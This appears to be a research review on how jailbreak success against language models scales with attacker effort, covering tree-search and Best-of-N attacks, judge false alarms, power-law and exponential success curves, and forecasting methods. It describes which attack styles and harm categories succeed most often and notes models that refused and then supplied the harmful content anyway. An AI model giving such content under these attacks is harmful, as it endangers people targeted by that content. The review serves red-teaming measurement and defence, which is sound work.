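Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later on Fable 5.1. The strongest attack was a tree search, in which an attacking model writes several prompts, drops the ones that get poor results, and develops the others based on the target's responses. The tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8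 and 0.04% against Fable 5.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of adapting. The tree-search figures measure success per request after a full search, while the fixed-disguise figures measure success per attempt, with six disguises tried on each request. But even if every successful disguise had broken a different request, the attack success rate per request would have been only 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

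The benefit of the tree search depended on the target model. A single persuasive rewording, without feedback, succeeded on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 but 7.6% against Fable 5.1, close to the tree search's 8.8%. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. On both models, about half of the tree search's successes came in the first of its three rounds. Franco infers that more rounds bring diminishing returns, but three rounds are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve in a hundred.

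He and colleagues ran the same tree-search method for up to 100 calls and compared it with Best-of-N, the random-variation attack used by Hughes and colleagues. Against GPT-4o, the tree search had an ASR of 85.0% and Best-of-N had 54.5%, close to the 50% that Hughes and colleagues had measured on a smaller set of HarmBench requests with a different judge. Against the larger gpt-oss model, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, the tree search reached 22.5% and Best-of-N reached 71.0%. Another attack that learns from earlier attempts also did badly on gpt-oss. He and colleagues suggest that this model's refusals are too uniform for an attacker to learn much from them, which wouldn't hinder Best-of-N because it varies requests at random.

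So neither approach is stronger in general. Best-of-N overtaking a tree search also doesn't prove that learning stops being useful, because the two attacks write very different prompts. Nguyen and colleagues faced a similar problem when comparing two attacks on Vicuna, a 2023 model. One attack repeatedly rewrote its prompts, and the other used a fixed fictional scenario. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could draw up to 25 responses and the scenario could draw one, but 50 points lower when both could draw five. Equalizing the number of responses also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

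### Measuring effort in computing

Counting calls to the target model leaves out the compute an attacker uses between them. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four kinds of attack by the compute they use, measured in FLOP. The first optimises the prompt by mathematical search, the second has a model refine its own attacks, the third samples many candidates and selects among them, and the fourth uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates prompts over many generations.

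*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which makes a similar comparison, says the total has to include the computing used by the target, the attacking model and the judge. The target uses computing to write responses, and some attacks need further calculations inside it to find out how a change in the prompt would alter its output. The argument for FLOP is that the total doesn't depend on which chips run the attack or how efficiently they run it, whereas the time taken can differ by orders of magnitude. The objections from He and colleagues still apply to commercial targets, because outsiders can't measure how much computing those targets use.

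Wang and colleagues fitted the relation between computing and success with a saturating exponential. In its simplest form this is

success = A(1 − e^(−C/k))

where C is the computing spent, A is the ceiling, and k sets how quickly the attack approaches it. Spending k gives 63% of the ceiling, 2k gives 86% and 3k gives 95%. A can be below 100%, and once an attacker is near the ceiling, further spending buys almost nothing. Under the power law of Hughes and colleagues, success keeps creeping towards 100%.

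A defender could ignore very large budgets if attack success had a real ceiling, but not if it kept rising as a power law. The evidence doesn't settle which curve is right, partly because Wang and colleagues measured a success score against computation, while Hughes and colleagues counted how many requests succeeded after a given number of attempts. A slow power law can also look like a ceiling when the horizontal axis isn't logarithmic. On the power law for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the last 1,000 of 10,000 attempts add only about half a percentage point to the success rate.

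The comparison between attacks may be more useful than the exact shape of the curves. Attacks in which a model rewrites prompts tended to gain more success per FLOP than those based on mathematical optimisation. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the two from the same starting state, and the prompt-based updates made better progress. The prompt-based attacks were also both highly successful and highly stealthy.

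Attack success depended strongly on the kind of harm, and misinformation was typically the easiest to obtain. Franco also found misinformation among the worst categories for Fable 5, at 21.7%. But Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. A single curve for all requests hides these differences, and a benchmark with more misinformation requests could make one model look weaker while barely changing another's results.

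### How a judge's errors build up

All of these curves depend on a judge, and the judge's false alarms accumulate over attempts just as real successes do. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at 0.1%, this chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. After 10,000 attempts a false success is almost certain, so the measured ASR would be nearly 100% even for a target that never failed.

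Automated judges sometimes count failed attacks as successes, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of attempts. In a comparison of judges by Wan and colleagues, a human annotator labeled 992 of 1,040 responses as unsuccessful attacks. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged six of these as successful, or 0.6%. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, wrongly flagged 2.0%, a search for refusal phrases 2.7%, and OpenAI's moderation tool 4.5%. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.6% would produce at least one false success on 45% of requests within 100 failed attempts, and a rate of 2.0% would do so on 87%.

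The formula overstates the false ASR because errors are not fully independent. OpenAI's tool often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, so its mistakes would recur on the same few requests. When the error rate varies between requests in this way, the average false ASR rises more slowly with N, just as the true ASR does when some requests are harder than others.

An attacker that uses the judge's scores to choose its next prompt may also find prompts that the judge wrongly scores as successful. In Franco's study, a fast automated judge guided the attacks, and a panel of five models from different developers reviewed every response it had flagged. A request counted as broken only if at least four of the five agreed. One attack refined its prompts in eight parallel streams of up to 12 rounds each, for up to 96 attempts per request. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of this attack's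 flagged successes against Opus 4.8 and 29.6% against Fable 5. On the same two models, it confirmed between 54% and 60% for the tree search and the single persuasive rewording, which made fewer attempts. This is consistent with false successes accumulating with attempts, though the attacks differ in other ways too.

### Stopping at the first flagged response

To save money, Hughes and colleagues normally stopped trying a request once the judge had flagged a response. This can understate the attack success rate after human review, because if a reviewer rejects the flagged response, the request counts as a failure even though the attacker still had attempts left.

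Suppose that on each attempt the target complies with probability p and the judge raises a false alarm with probability f. Given enough attempts, every run will eventually stop on one or the other, and the share that stop on a real success is p/(p + f). If the two probabilities are equal, the ASR after review can't exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. This is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off. Hughes and colleagues say that the plateau wrongly suggests a limit on the attack, and propose resuming each search from where the false alarm ended it.

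The automatic curve is thus too high and the reviewed curve is too low. Human review is still the better basis for a claim about a target, and early stopping reduces the reading it requires. With one flagged response per request, a person reads at most 159 responses for each model, whereas judging every response by hand could mean reading more than a million.

Reviewing the responses that the first judge marked as successes can't recover the ones it missed. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes that Wan and colleagues' annotator found. If misses are random, they matter less in a test with many attempts than a similar number of false alarms would. An attacker who has succeeded once will probably succeed again, so a judge that detects only half of the successes makes the attack seem to need about twice as many attempts. But misses can also cluster. Of the 16 successes that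 the classifier missed on Llama 3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, and the classifier might have kept missing successes on those requests even with more attempts.

A judge needs a very low rate of false alarms if no person will check its results. When people will check the results it flags, a more sensitive judge is better, because they can remove false alarms but never see the successful attacks it missed.

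### What counts as success

Judges also disagree because they define success differently. Hughes and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete, because an attacker could use fragments. Wan and colleagues distinguished between following the instruction and producing something that could cause harm. Their annotator accepted faulty steps as a success for requests about weapons or hacking, but counted fake news only if it was plausible enough to do damage. A joke headline failed under this rule, although a search for refusal phrases would have counted it as a success.

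Few researchers explain which definition they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate (ASR). Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging model.

The cutoff for success can make a large difference even when the judge and the definition stay the same. One judge in their experiment scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Franco's panel shows the same effect on newer models. The table combines results from the tree search and the persuasive rewording.

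| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 is the hardest model to attack, however many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 looks slightly less resistant than Fable 5.1 if one judge is enough, but about three times as resistant if all five must agree. Much of this change probably comes from one strict judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed 20% of the flagged responses, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%.

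Which judge is more lenient can depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that a classifier trained on human preferences gave the fictional-scenario attack a 0% success rate on three models, while a language model applying written criteria gave it 37.3%. For translated requests, the classifier gave 62.7% and the language model 2.7%. Subtracting a fixed amount from one judge's scores would therefore have made one of these comparisons worse.

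Both studies recommend that researchers state their definition of success and check the judge against human labels. Wan and colleagues add that a report should give the judge's instructions, version and cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects one response from many, because a judge that performs well on single responses can still fail when used to pick the most harmful-looking of 100.

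Human reviewers need to read the whole response, too. In a sample of responses that Franco's panel had unanimously judged harmful, about a fifth began with a refusal, a defence against the request or an educational framing. Most of these then supplied what the attacker had asked for. In one case the target declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things to recognise.

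## Why the average success curve resembles a power law, and where it departs from one

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts but only 0.004% after 1,000. The averages that Hughes and colleagues measured changed much more slowly. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten times as many attempts only about halved −log(ASR). According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the exponential curves average to something close to a power law because requests differ greatly in p, and a small number of very hard ones slow the rise of the average success rate.

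Schaeffer and colleagues first checked that individual tasks behave as the formula predicts. The cleanest test used 128 maths problems, each of which small open models had attempted 10,000 times independently. On each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. They found the same pattern for harmful requests, but those data suit the test less well because Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a request once an attempt had succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as a minor correction that does not affect their theorems.

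### How unequal requests produce a power law

Let f(p) be the density of p across requests, meaning how common each value of p is. The average failure rate after N attempts, F(N), is the share of requests that have not yet yielded:

F(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

When N is large, (1 − p)^N is close to zero unless p is small. The attacker has almost certainly succeeded already on any request with p well above 1/N, so only the density near p = 0 still matters. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Now suppose that near zero the density has the form C p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. Then

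F(N) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp

Substituting u = Np moves every N outside the integral:

F(N) ≈ C N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on N. The average failure rate therefore follows a power law in N with exponent b, even though the failure rate for each request falls exponentially.

With a density of this form, the share of requests with p below a small threshold is proportional to the threshold raised to the power b. If b is 0.3, lowering the threshold tenfold halves the share. After 1,000 attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with p below about one in a thousand. After 10,000, they are mostly those with p below one in ten thousand, and there are half as many of them.

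Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, −log(ASR) follows a power law with exponent b at large N. They also prove the converse under mild technical conditions. Easy requests don't affect the exponent. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and any upper limit, b is 1. If p is spread evenly between 0.01 and an upper limit, there is no power law, because no request is hard enough to resist many thousands of attempts.

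Hughes and colleagues fitted exponents from 0.26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 on GPT-4o mini for their text attacks. An exponent below 1 means the density of requests rises as p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, approaches zero, so very hard requests are common.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why a benchmark would have this spread of difficulty. Designers may deliberately choose tasks of varied difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to notice and publish a power law than a messier curve. In either case, the exponent would depend partly on the benchmark. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their fitted parameters describe one combination of requests, attacker, target and judge, and may change with any of them. A developer could change the exponent by adding harder requests to the test, without changing the model.

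### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice for p because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and behaves like a power near zero. It has two parameters, α and β, with mean α/(α + β) and a density close to zero that is proportional to p^(α−1), so α plays the role of b. Feng and colleagues give the exact failure rate:

F(N) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N))

With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the mean p is 10%, and the failure rate is close to 2.06/√N at large N. The table compares this benchmark with one in which every request has p = 0.1.

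| Attempts | ASR if every p is 0.1 | ASR with Beta(0.5, 4.5) | Failure rate with Beta | −log(ASR) with Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.900 | 2.303 |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 0.547 | 0.791 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 80% | 0.202 | 0.226 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 93% | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 98% | 0.021 | 0.021 |

A tester who made one attempt per request could not tell these benchmarks apart. After 100 attempts per request, attacks have succeeded on almost every request in the first benchmark, but a fifth of the requests in the second remain unbroken. About 23% of the requests in the second have p below 0.01, and 7% have p below 0.001. For a given average p, the ASR after more than one attempt is always lower when p varies between requests than when it is the same for all of them.

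The last two columns matter for the disputes below because some researchers plot −log(ASR) and others plot the failure rate. The two are nearly equal when ASR is close to 100%, since −log(1 − x) is close to x when the failure rate x is small, but they differ considerably at low ASR. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the slope of the failure rate in this example is 0.22 between 1 and 10 attempts and 0.43 between 10 and 100, then settles near 0.5. The slope of −log(ASR) stays between 0.46 and 0.54 throughout. The same attack can therefore look like a power law from the start when plotted as −log(ASR) but bend noticeably when plotted as the failure rate.

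### Why Llama 3 8B was an exception

In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, one target did not follow a power law. On Llama 3 8B, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law would allow. (This is the opposite of the levelling-off that Hughes and colleagues saw for Llama 3 after human review, which came from stopping at false alarms.)

The theorems explain why Llama 3 8B is an exception. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so no request had a p close enough to zero to keep the average failure rate up. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly all of the hardest requests, the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for a single request. Individual requests followed the same exponential formula on Llama 3 8B as on the other targets, but fewer of them were very hard.

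### Strong attacks and exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that an attacker can bring about this faster regime. They sampled responses to harmful requests many times, first with the plain requests and then with a string added to each, crafted by one of two established automated methods. The paper calls adding the string prompt injection, although the string is part of the attacker's own message and not hidden in other material.

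Without the string, or with a weak one, the failure rate fell slowly, as a power law. With a strong one, it fell much faster, and Halder and colleagues describe it with an additional exponential factor:

F(N) ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

The hardest request determines μ. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the formula reduces to the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues, with ν in place of b. If the hardest request has p = 0.01, the exponential factor is 0.99^N, which is 0.90 at 10 attempts, 0.37 at 100 and 0.00004 at 1,000. The curve then looks like a power law for the first few dozen attempts and drops far below it later. Halder and colleagues prove that the formula holds at large N, given an assumption about how many requests lie close to the hardest one.

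Halder and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the target's safety training. With the added strings, Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from a power law, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to one. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes qualitatively consistent behaviour in models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and on two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench.

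The researchers borrow a model from physics to explain how an added string could have this effect. A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atoms influence each other in random, conflicting ways, so it has many low-energy arrangements. In their model, a response is a long string of +1s and −1s. The prompt sets the random influences between positions, and responses with lower energy are more likely. These responses fall into clusters, and the researchers label some of the clusters unsafe.

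In the model, the added string acts like a magnetic field that pulls responses towards the unsafe clusters. A short string corresponds to a weak field, which raises the chance of an unsafe response but leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, and the failure rate follows a power law. When the string is long, the field is strong and even the safest prompts have a real chance of an unsafe response, so μ rises above zero and the failure rate falls exponentially.

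The formula holds whenever every request has a p above some fixed floor, whatever the cause, so it doesn't depend on the spin-glass model. That model shows that an attack could create such a floor, but real responses are far more complicated than strings of two symbols, and many other explanations would also fit curves of the same general shape.

One of those explanations is error by the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses to every request, every request has a measured p of at least about 0.01, and these false alarms alone will make the measured failure rate fall exponentially at large N. Halder and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model as their judge. An attack that makes responses stranger could also make such errors more frequent.

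### How a finite benchmark runs out of hard requests

Marco Biroli, in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a simpler explanation of the exponential regime. The derivation of the power law treats the requests as a smooth distribution that extends all the way down to p = 0. A real benchmark is a list of perhaps a few hundred requests, and one of them is the hardest. With P requests, the average failure rate is a sum of P exponentials:

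F(N) = (1/P) × [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N]

Each term becomes negligible once N is well past 1/p for that request. The term for the hardest request lasts longest, and once the others are negligible, the average is a single exponential.

For example, in an invented benchmark of 31 requests, 16 have p = 0.1, 8 have 0.01, 4 have 0.001, 2 have 0.0001 and 1 has 0.00001. The number of requests halves with each tenfold drop in p, as it would for a power law with an exponent of 0.3.

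| Attempts | Expected number of requests still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 |

Up to 10,000 attempts, the number of requests left falls by somewhat more than half with each tenfold increase in attempts, which looks like a rough power law. Between 100,000 and 1,000,000 attempts, it falls by a factor of about 8,000. This drop is steeper because the attacker has run out of requests on the list, not because the target or the attack has changed. A longer list that included harder requests would have postponed it.

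The same thing happened with Llama 3 8B. Any finite benchmark in which every request has some chance of succeeding must eventually show exponential decline, so a power law can describe only a middle range of N.

Biroli looked for this effect in open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests from AdvBench. The main attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model. Biroli also checked the structure of the theory by randomly changing characters. The longest runs used 10,000 different altered versions of each request, with one response to each version.

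On Qwen2.5 3B, with responses judged by the Granite Guardian classifier, attacks on the hardest request succeeded about once in 100 attempts. The failure rate followed Biroli's theory until about 100 attempts, then fell exponentially. When Biroli computed the curve for random subsets of the requests, it turned exponential earlier for smaller subsets, as the finite-benchmark argument predicts.

Benchmark length can't fully explain the difference between the slow and fast regimes in Halder and colleagues' results, because both regimes came from the same benchmarks. But it can still matter, because a stronger attack raises p (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) on every request, including the hardest. If p on the hardest request rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, that request will probably succeed within a few thousand attempts instead of a few hundred thousand, and a curve that looked like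 a power law becomes exponential within the attempt budget. This can happen even if the attack sets no minimum p that would hold for every possible request.

The two explanations make different predictions about a larger benchmark. If the attack keeps p above some minimum, the exponential regime should begin at about the same N however many requests researchers add. If the benchmark is running out of hard requests, the regime should begin at a larger N as requests are added. Biroli's subsets support the second prediction, but only for attacks that vary requests at random, and Biroli describes the exponential regime as "consistent with" a finite-size effect. The theory doesn't cover attacks that refine a prompt step by step, including both methods that Halder and colleagues used. Settling the matter would require repeating the subset analysis on those attacks.

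Errors by the judge also weaken Biroli's evidence. In a blind human audit, only 14% of the Qwen2.5 3B responses that Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful. An apparent success rate of 1 in 100 on the hardest request may therefore reflect the judge's false-alarm rate more than the target's behavior. Of the responses flagged by the HarmBench classifier, 79% were harmful. With that classifier as the judge, the benchmark did not run out of hard requests within 10,000 attempts. Biroli estimates that this would take about 20,000.

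### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli's second objection is that even the middle range does not follow a clean power law. If it did, the slope of the failure rate on logarithmic axes would settle at a constant. In Biroli's data, the slope rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after hundreds of attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

In Biroli's theory, an attempt has to overcome a barrier that is fixed for each request, representing the target's baseline safety, and a random barrier that differs between versions of the same request. Averaging over the versions gives each request a single effective barrier E, with p = e^(−E). Across requests, E roughly follows a bell curve, so p roughly follows a log-normal distribution.

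A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law does. In the Beta example, 23% of requests have p below 0.01, 7% below 0.001 and 2% below 0.0001, so each tenfold reduction in p leaves slightly under a third of them. Biroli's fitted values for Qwen2.5 7B imply shares of about 45%, 8% and 0.3% at the same thresholds. Here the first tenfold reduction leaves about a sixth of the requests and the next leaves a twenty-fifth. As the attacker moves on to harder requests, the share remaining falls faster, and the slope keeps increasing roughly in proportion to log N.

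The low starting value of 0.1 is weak evidence against a power law. Biroli measured the slope of the failure rate, which in the Beta example is only 0.16 at two attempts, even though that example becomes an exact power law at large N. Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(ASR), which is much straighter at small N in the same example. The continued rise is harder to reconcile with a power law, because the slope for a Beta distribution would level off at α. Under Granite Guardian, the benchmark began running out of hard requests at around 100 attempts, which may explain some of the rise. But the slope also increased under the HarmBench classifier, where many hard requests remained.

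Biroli's results come from fairly small open models and a single main dataset, so they don't show that the curves for Claude or GPT-4o would bend the same way. A slowly changing slope can look constant over two or three orders of magnitude, the range most studies cover. The difference becomes serious when forecasting methods built on these theories extend the line to much larger numbers of attempts.

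In Biroli's theory, if two targets have the same average barrier, the one whose barriers vary more between requests is weaker against a few attempts and stronger against very many. Its easiest requests succeed early, but its hardest ones take more attempts than any in the more uniform target. This holds even if the assumed distribution isn't exactly right. Which target is safer depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and whether the hardest requests are also the most dangerous.

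### Requests that never yield

All of these theories assume that every request has some chance of succeeding. If a share π of the requests has p = 0, those requests fail at every N, so ASR can't rise above 1 − π. If 10% of requests had p = 0 and the rest followed the Beta example, ASR would be 72% after 100 attempts and 88% after 10,000, and it would never pass 90%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a pattern that resembles this. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests, disguising the request in the same way each time. The targets were open models with a defence that makes the model assess each request before answering it. On Qwen2.5 7B, 1.8% of attempts succeeded. If every request had shared that probability, at least one of the 100 attempts would have succeeded for 83% of requests, but this happened for only 22%. On Llama 3.1 8B, 4.7% of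 attempts succeeded. The same calculation gives 99% of requests, but the measured figure was 67%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the successes as falling into two groups, with some requests yielding on nearly every attempt and others only rarely. A large share never yielded at all. They tried to fit the data with a group at p = 0 plus a Beta distribution for everything else, and the fit failed even at the number of attempts they had measured:

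| Target | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0% | 9.3% |

They conclude that a single Beta distribution can't represent these requests, and they don't predict success rates beyond 100 attempts. They chose parameters to match summary statistics such as the average, so a different fitting method might have come closer. Still, a Beta distribution has only two parameters, which makes it hard to fit both requests where attacks almost always succeed and requests where they succeed once or twice in a hundred attempts.

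If 100 attempts at a request all fail, p may still be above zero. When p is 0.01, 100 attempts will all fail 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, N failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3/N, which is 3% after 100 attempts and 0.03% after 10,000. No number of failures can distinguish a p of zero from a very small one.

The claim that enough attempts will break anything is therefore an assumption built into the curves. In the formula −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), ASR approaches 100% whatever the values of a and b, and the same is true of any Beta distribution. After 10,000 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% of the requests had still not succeeded. The data are consistent with the power law continuing, which would raise ASR from 78% to about 88% at 100,000 attempts, and also with the remaining requests all having p = 0, which would keep ASR at 78%.

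p may not often be exactly zero, because a language model picks each word at random from a distribution that gives almost every word some chance. Nearly any response is therefore possible in principle. But many services exclude the least likely words, and a separate filter may block a prompt every time it appears, so p can still be zero.

Zhang and colleagues observed this second effect when they placed a classifier in front of the target. One attack sent each of 100 requests 100 times in the same disguised form. Ten requests got past the classifier every time, 86 never did, and four did on some attempts. Another attack sent 100 differently spelled versions of each request, and 53 requests got past the same classifier at least once. The attacks also used different disguises, so the variation in spelling may not explain the whole gap. A request can evidently have a p of practically zero under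 one attack and a much higher p under another, so a ceiling measured with one attack doesn't necessarily apply to others.

As the judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, they can also hide a group of unbreakable requests, because those requests get counted as broken and the curve no longer levels off below 100%. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes under repeated sampling come from harmful knowledge that safety training had only made less likely to appear, or from incoherent responses that happen to pass the judge. If many are incoherent responses, the measured curves overstate how close to 100% an attacker can get.

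Whether p is zero or one in a billion hardly matters to a single attacker, who would need about 700 million attempts for an even chance of success if p were one in a billion. But at that same p, a model that answers billions of queries a day could give a harmful response every day.

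## Predicting success at large numbers of attempts from small tests

Researchers have tried to forecast from small tests by extending the measured success curve, estimating how difficulty varies between requests, or predicting the most dangerous query among many different ones. For repeated attempts at a fixed list of requests, forecasts at ten times the number of attempts tested have usually been right to within a few percentage points. There is little evidence to support forecasts that go much further.

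### Extending a straight line

The simplest forecast uses the power law found by Hughes and colleagues, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. They fitted this line to the average success rates over the first 1,000 attempts. They left out the first five points and spaced the rest evenly on a logarithmic scale so that the crowded points at large N would not dominate the fit. They then extended the line to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

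On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASR was 41.2% after 100 text attempts and 62.7% after 1,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.887 to 0.467, or 53% of its earlier value. If it falls by the same proportion between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, it reaches 0.246. That gives an ASR of 78.2%, and the measured figure was 78.0%. A real forecast is harder, because the published averages at 100 and 1,000 attempts use data from the whole run.

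The real forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). For comparison, a forecast that assumed no rise in ASR between 1,000 and 10,000 text attempts would have been off by about 15 points on average, the amount ASR rose on the six Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR. Hughes and colleagues attribute this partly to their averaging method, which assigned a single-attempt success probability, p, of zero to any request that failed on all 1,000 attempts. Some of those requests would have succeeded with more attempts. The researchers tried instead giving each one a small random p, between the lowest value estimated for any successful request and about one-thirtieth of that value. The forecast error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5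 Sonnet. But with image attacks, the new forecasts were 32 points too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had chosen the range using GPT-4o mini, which was much easier to break, and the failed requests on the more robust models probably had lower values of p.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to using regression at all. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent measurements with equal uncertainty. Here every point comes from the same recorded attempts, so one lucky early success shifts much of the curve, and the uncertainty varies with N. The line may also be straight over the range tested and bend at larger N. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that falls quickly with N and a small term that falls slowly, a short test mostly measures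 the large term, but the small term determines the failure rate at large N.

In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, line fits often predicted success rates above 100%. This problem comes from fitting a line to the logarithm of the success rate, which is how they describe the method. The formula that Hughes and colleagues used can't exceed 100%, but the other objections apply to it.

### Estimating how difficulty varies

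Since the hardest requests determine the curve at large N, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the distribution of p across requests and calculate the curve from it. A short test can't measure a small p. With 100 attempts per request, requests with p = 0.001 and p = 0.00001 will both usually produce no successes. Their estimator therefore sorts the requests into ranges by observed success rate, and the lowest range holds everything too rare to measure. The test shows how many requests belong in that range, though not where in it each one lies. The estimator then adjusts a smooth distribution until it predicts about the right number of requests in every range.

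On simulated data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the line fit's, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing for the same accuracy. On real data, the two methods gave similar exponents when they used every available attempt. Neither result shows how well this method predicts a real model's ASR from a small sample.

Kazdan, who had worked on that estimator, tested this with other colleagues. They took existing records of 10,000 attempts per task in coding, mathematics and jailbreaking, hid most of the attempts, and used the rest to forecast success within up to 1,000 attempts. The estimator did better than the line fit but consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts. They attribute the underestimates to the sorting into ranges, which made the estimator count too many tasks as very hard.

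They replaced it with a beta-binomial fit, which works directly from the number of successes. If p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, then

probability of s successes in n attempts = C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which s attempts succeed, and B is the beta function, a standard integral. A computer searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that p is low, and nobody has to decide whether it is zero.

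Tasks don't need equal numbers of attempts either. Kazdan and colleagues always made the next attempt at the task with the fewest successes so far, because whether an easy task succeeds on 25% or 75% of attempts hardly matters when N is large. The combined method came closest to the true curve across their models and datasets. They could not isolate how much of the improvement on real data came from choosing tasks this way.

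### A forecast anchored to the measured rate

Feng and colleagues use the same beta-binomial fit in a method they call SABER, and add a shortcut. With a Beta distribution, the failure rate at large N is close to K N^(−α), where K is a constant. After a test with n attempts per request, we therefore have

1 − ASR@n ≈ K n^(−α) and 1 − ASR@N ≈ K N^(−α)

Dividing the second expression by the first removes K:

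predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose that attacks succeed on 75% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the value Feng and colleagues fitted for random text variation against GPT-4.1-mini. After 1,000 attempts, the fraction of the remaining 25% still unbroken should be (100/1,000)^0.37, or 0.427. That is 10.7% of all requests, so the predicted ASR is 89.3%. In the real experiment, the forecast was 89.4% and the measured ASR was 92.6%.

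The formula in effect gives each unbroken request a 57% chance of being broken in the next 900 attempts. The experiment's baseline method set p equal to the observed success rate, which is zero for an unbroken request, so it gave these requests no chance of being broken. It predicted an overall success rate of 77.2%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on twelve combinations of three attacks, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, then used 100 randomly chosen attempts per request to forecast the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000). The average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

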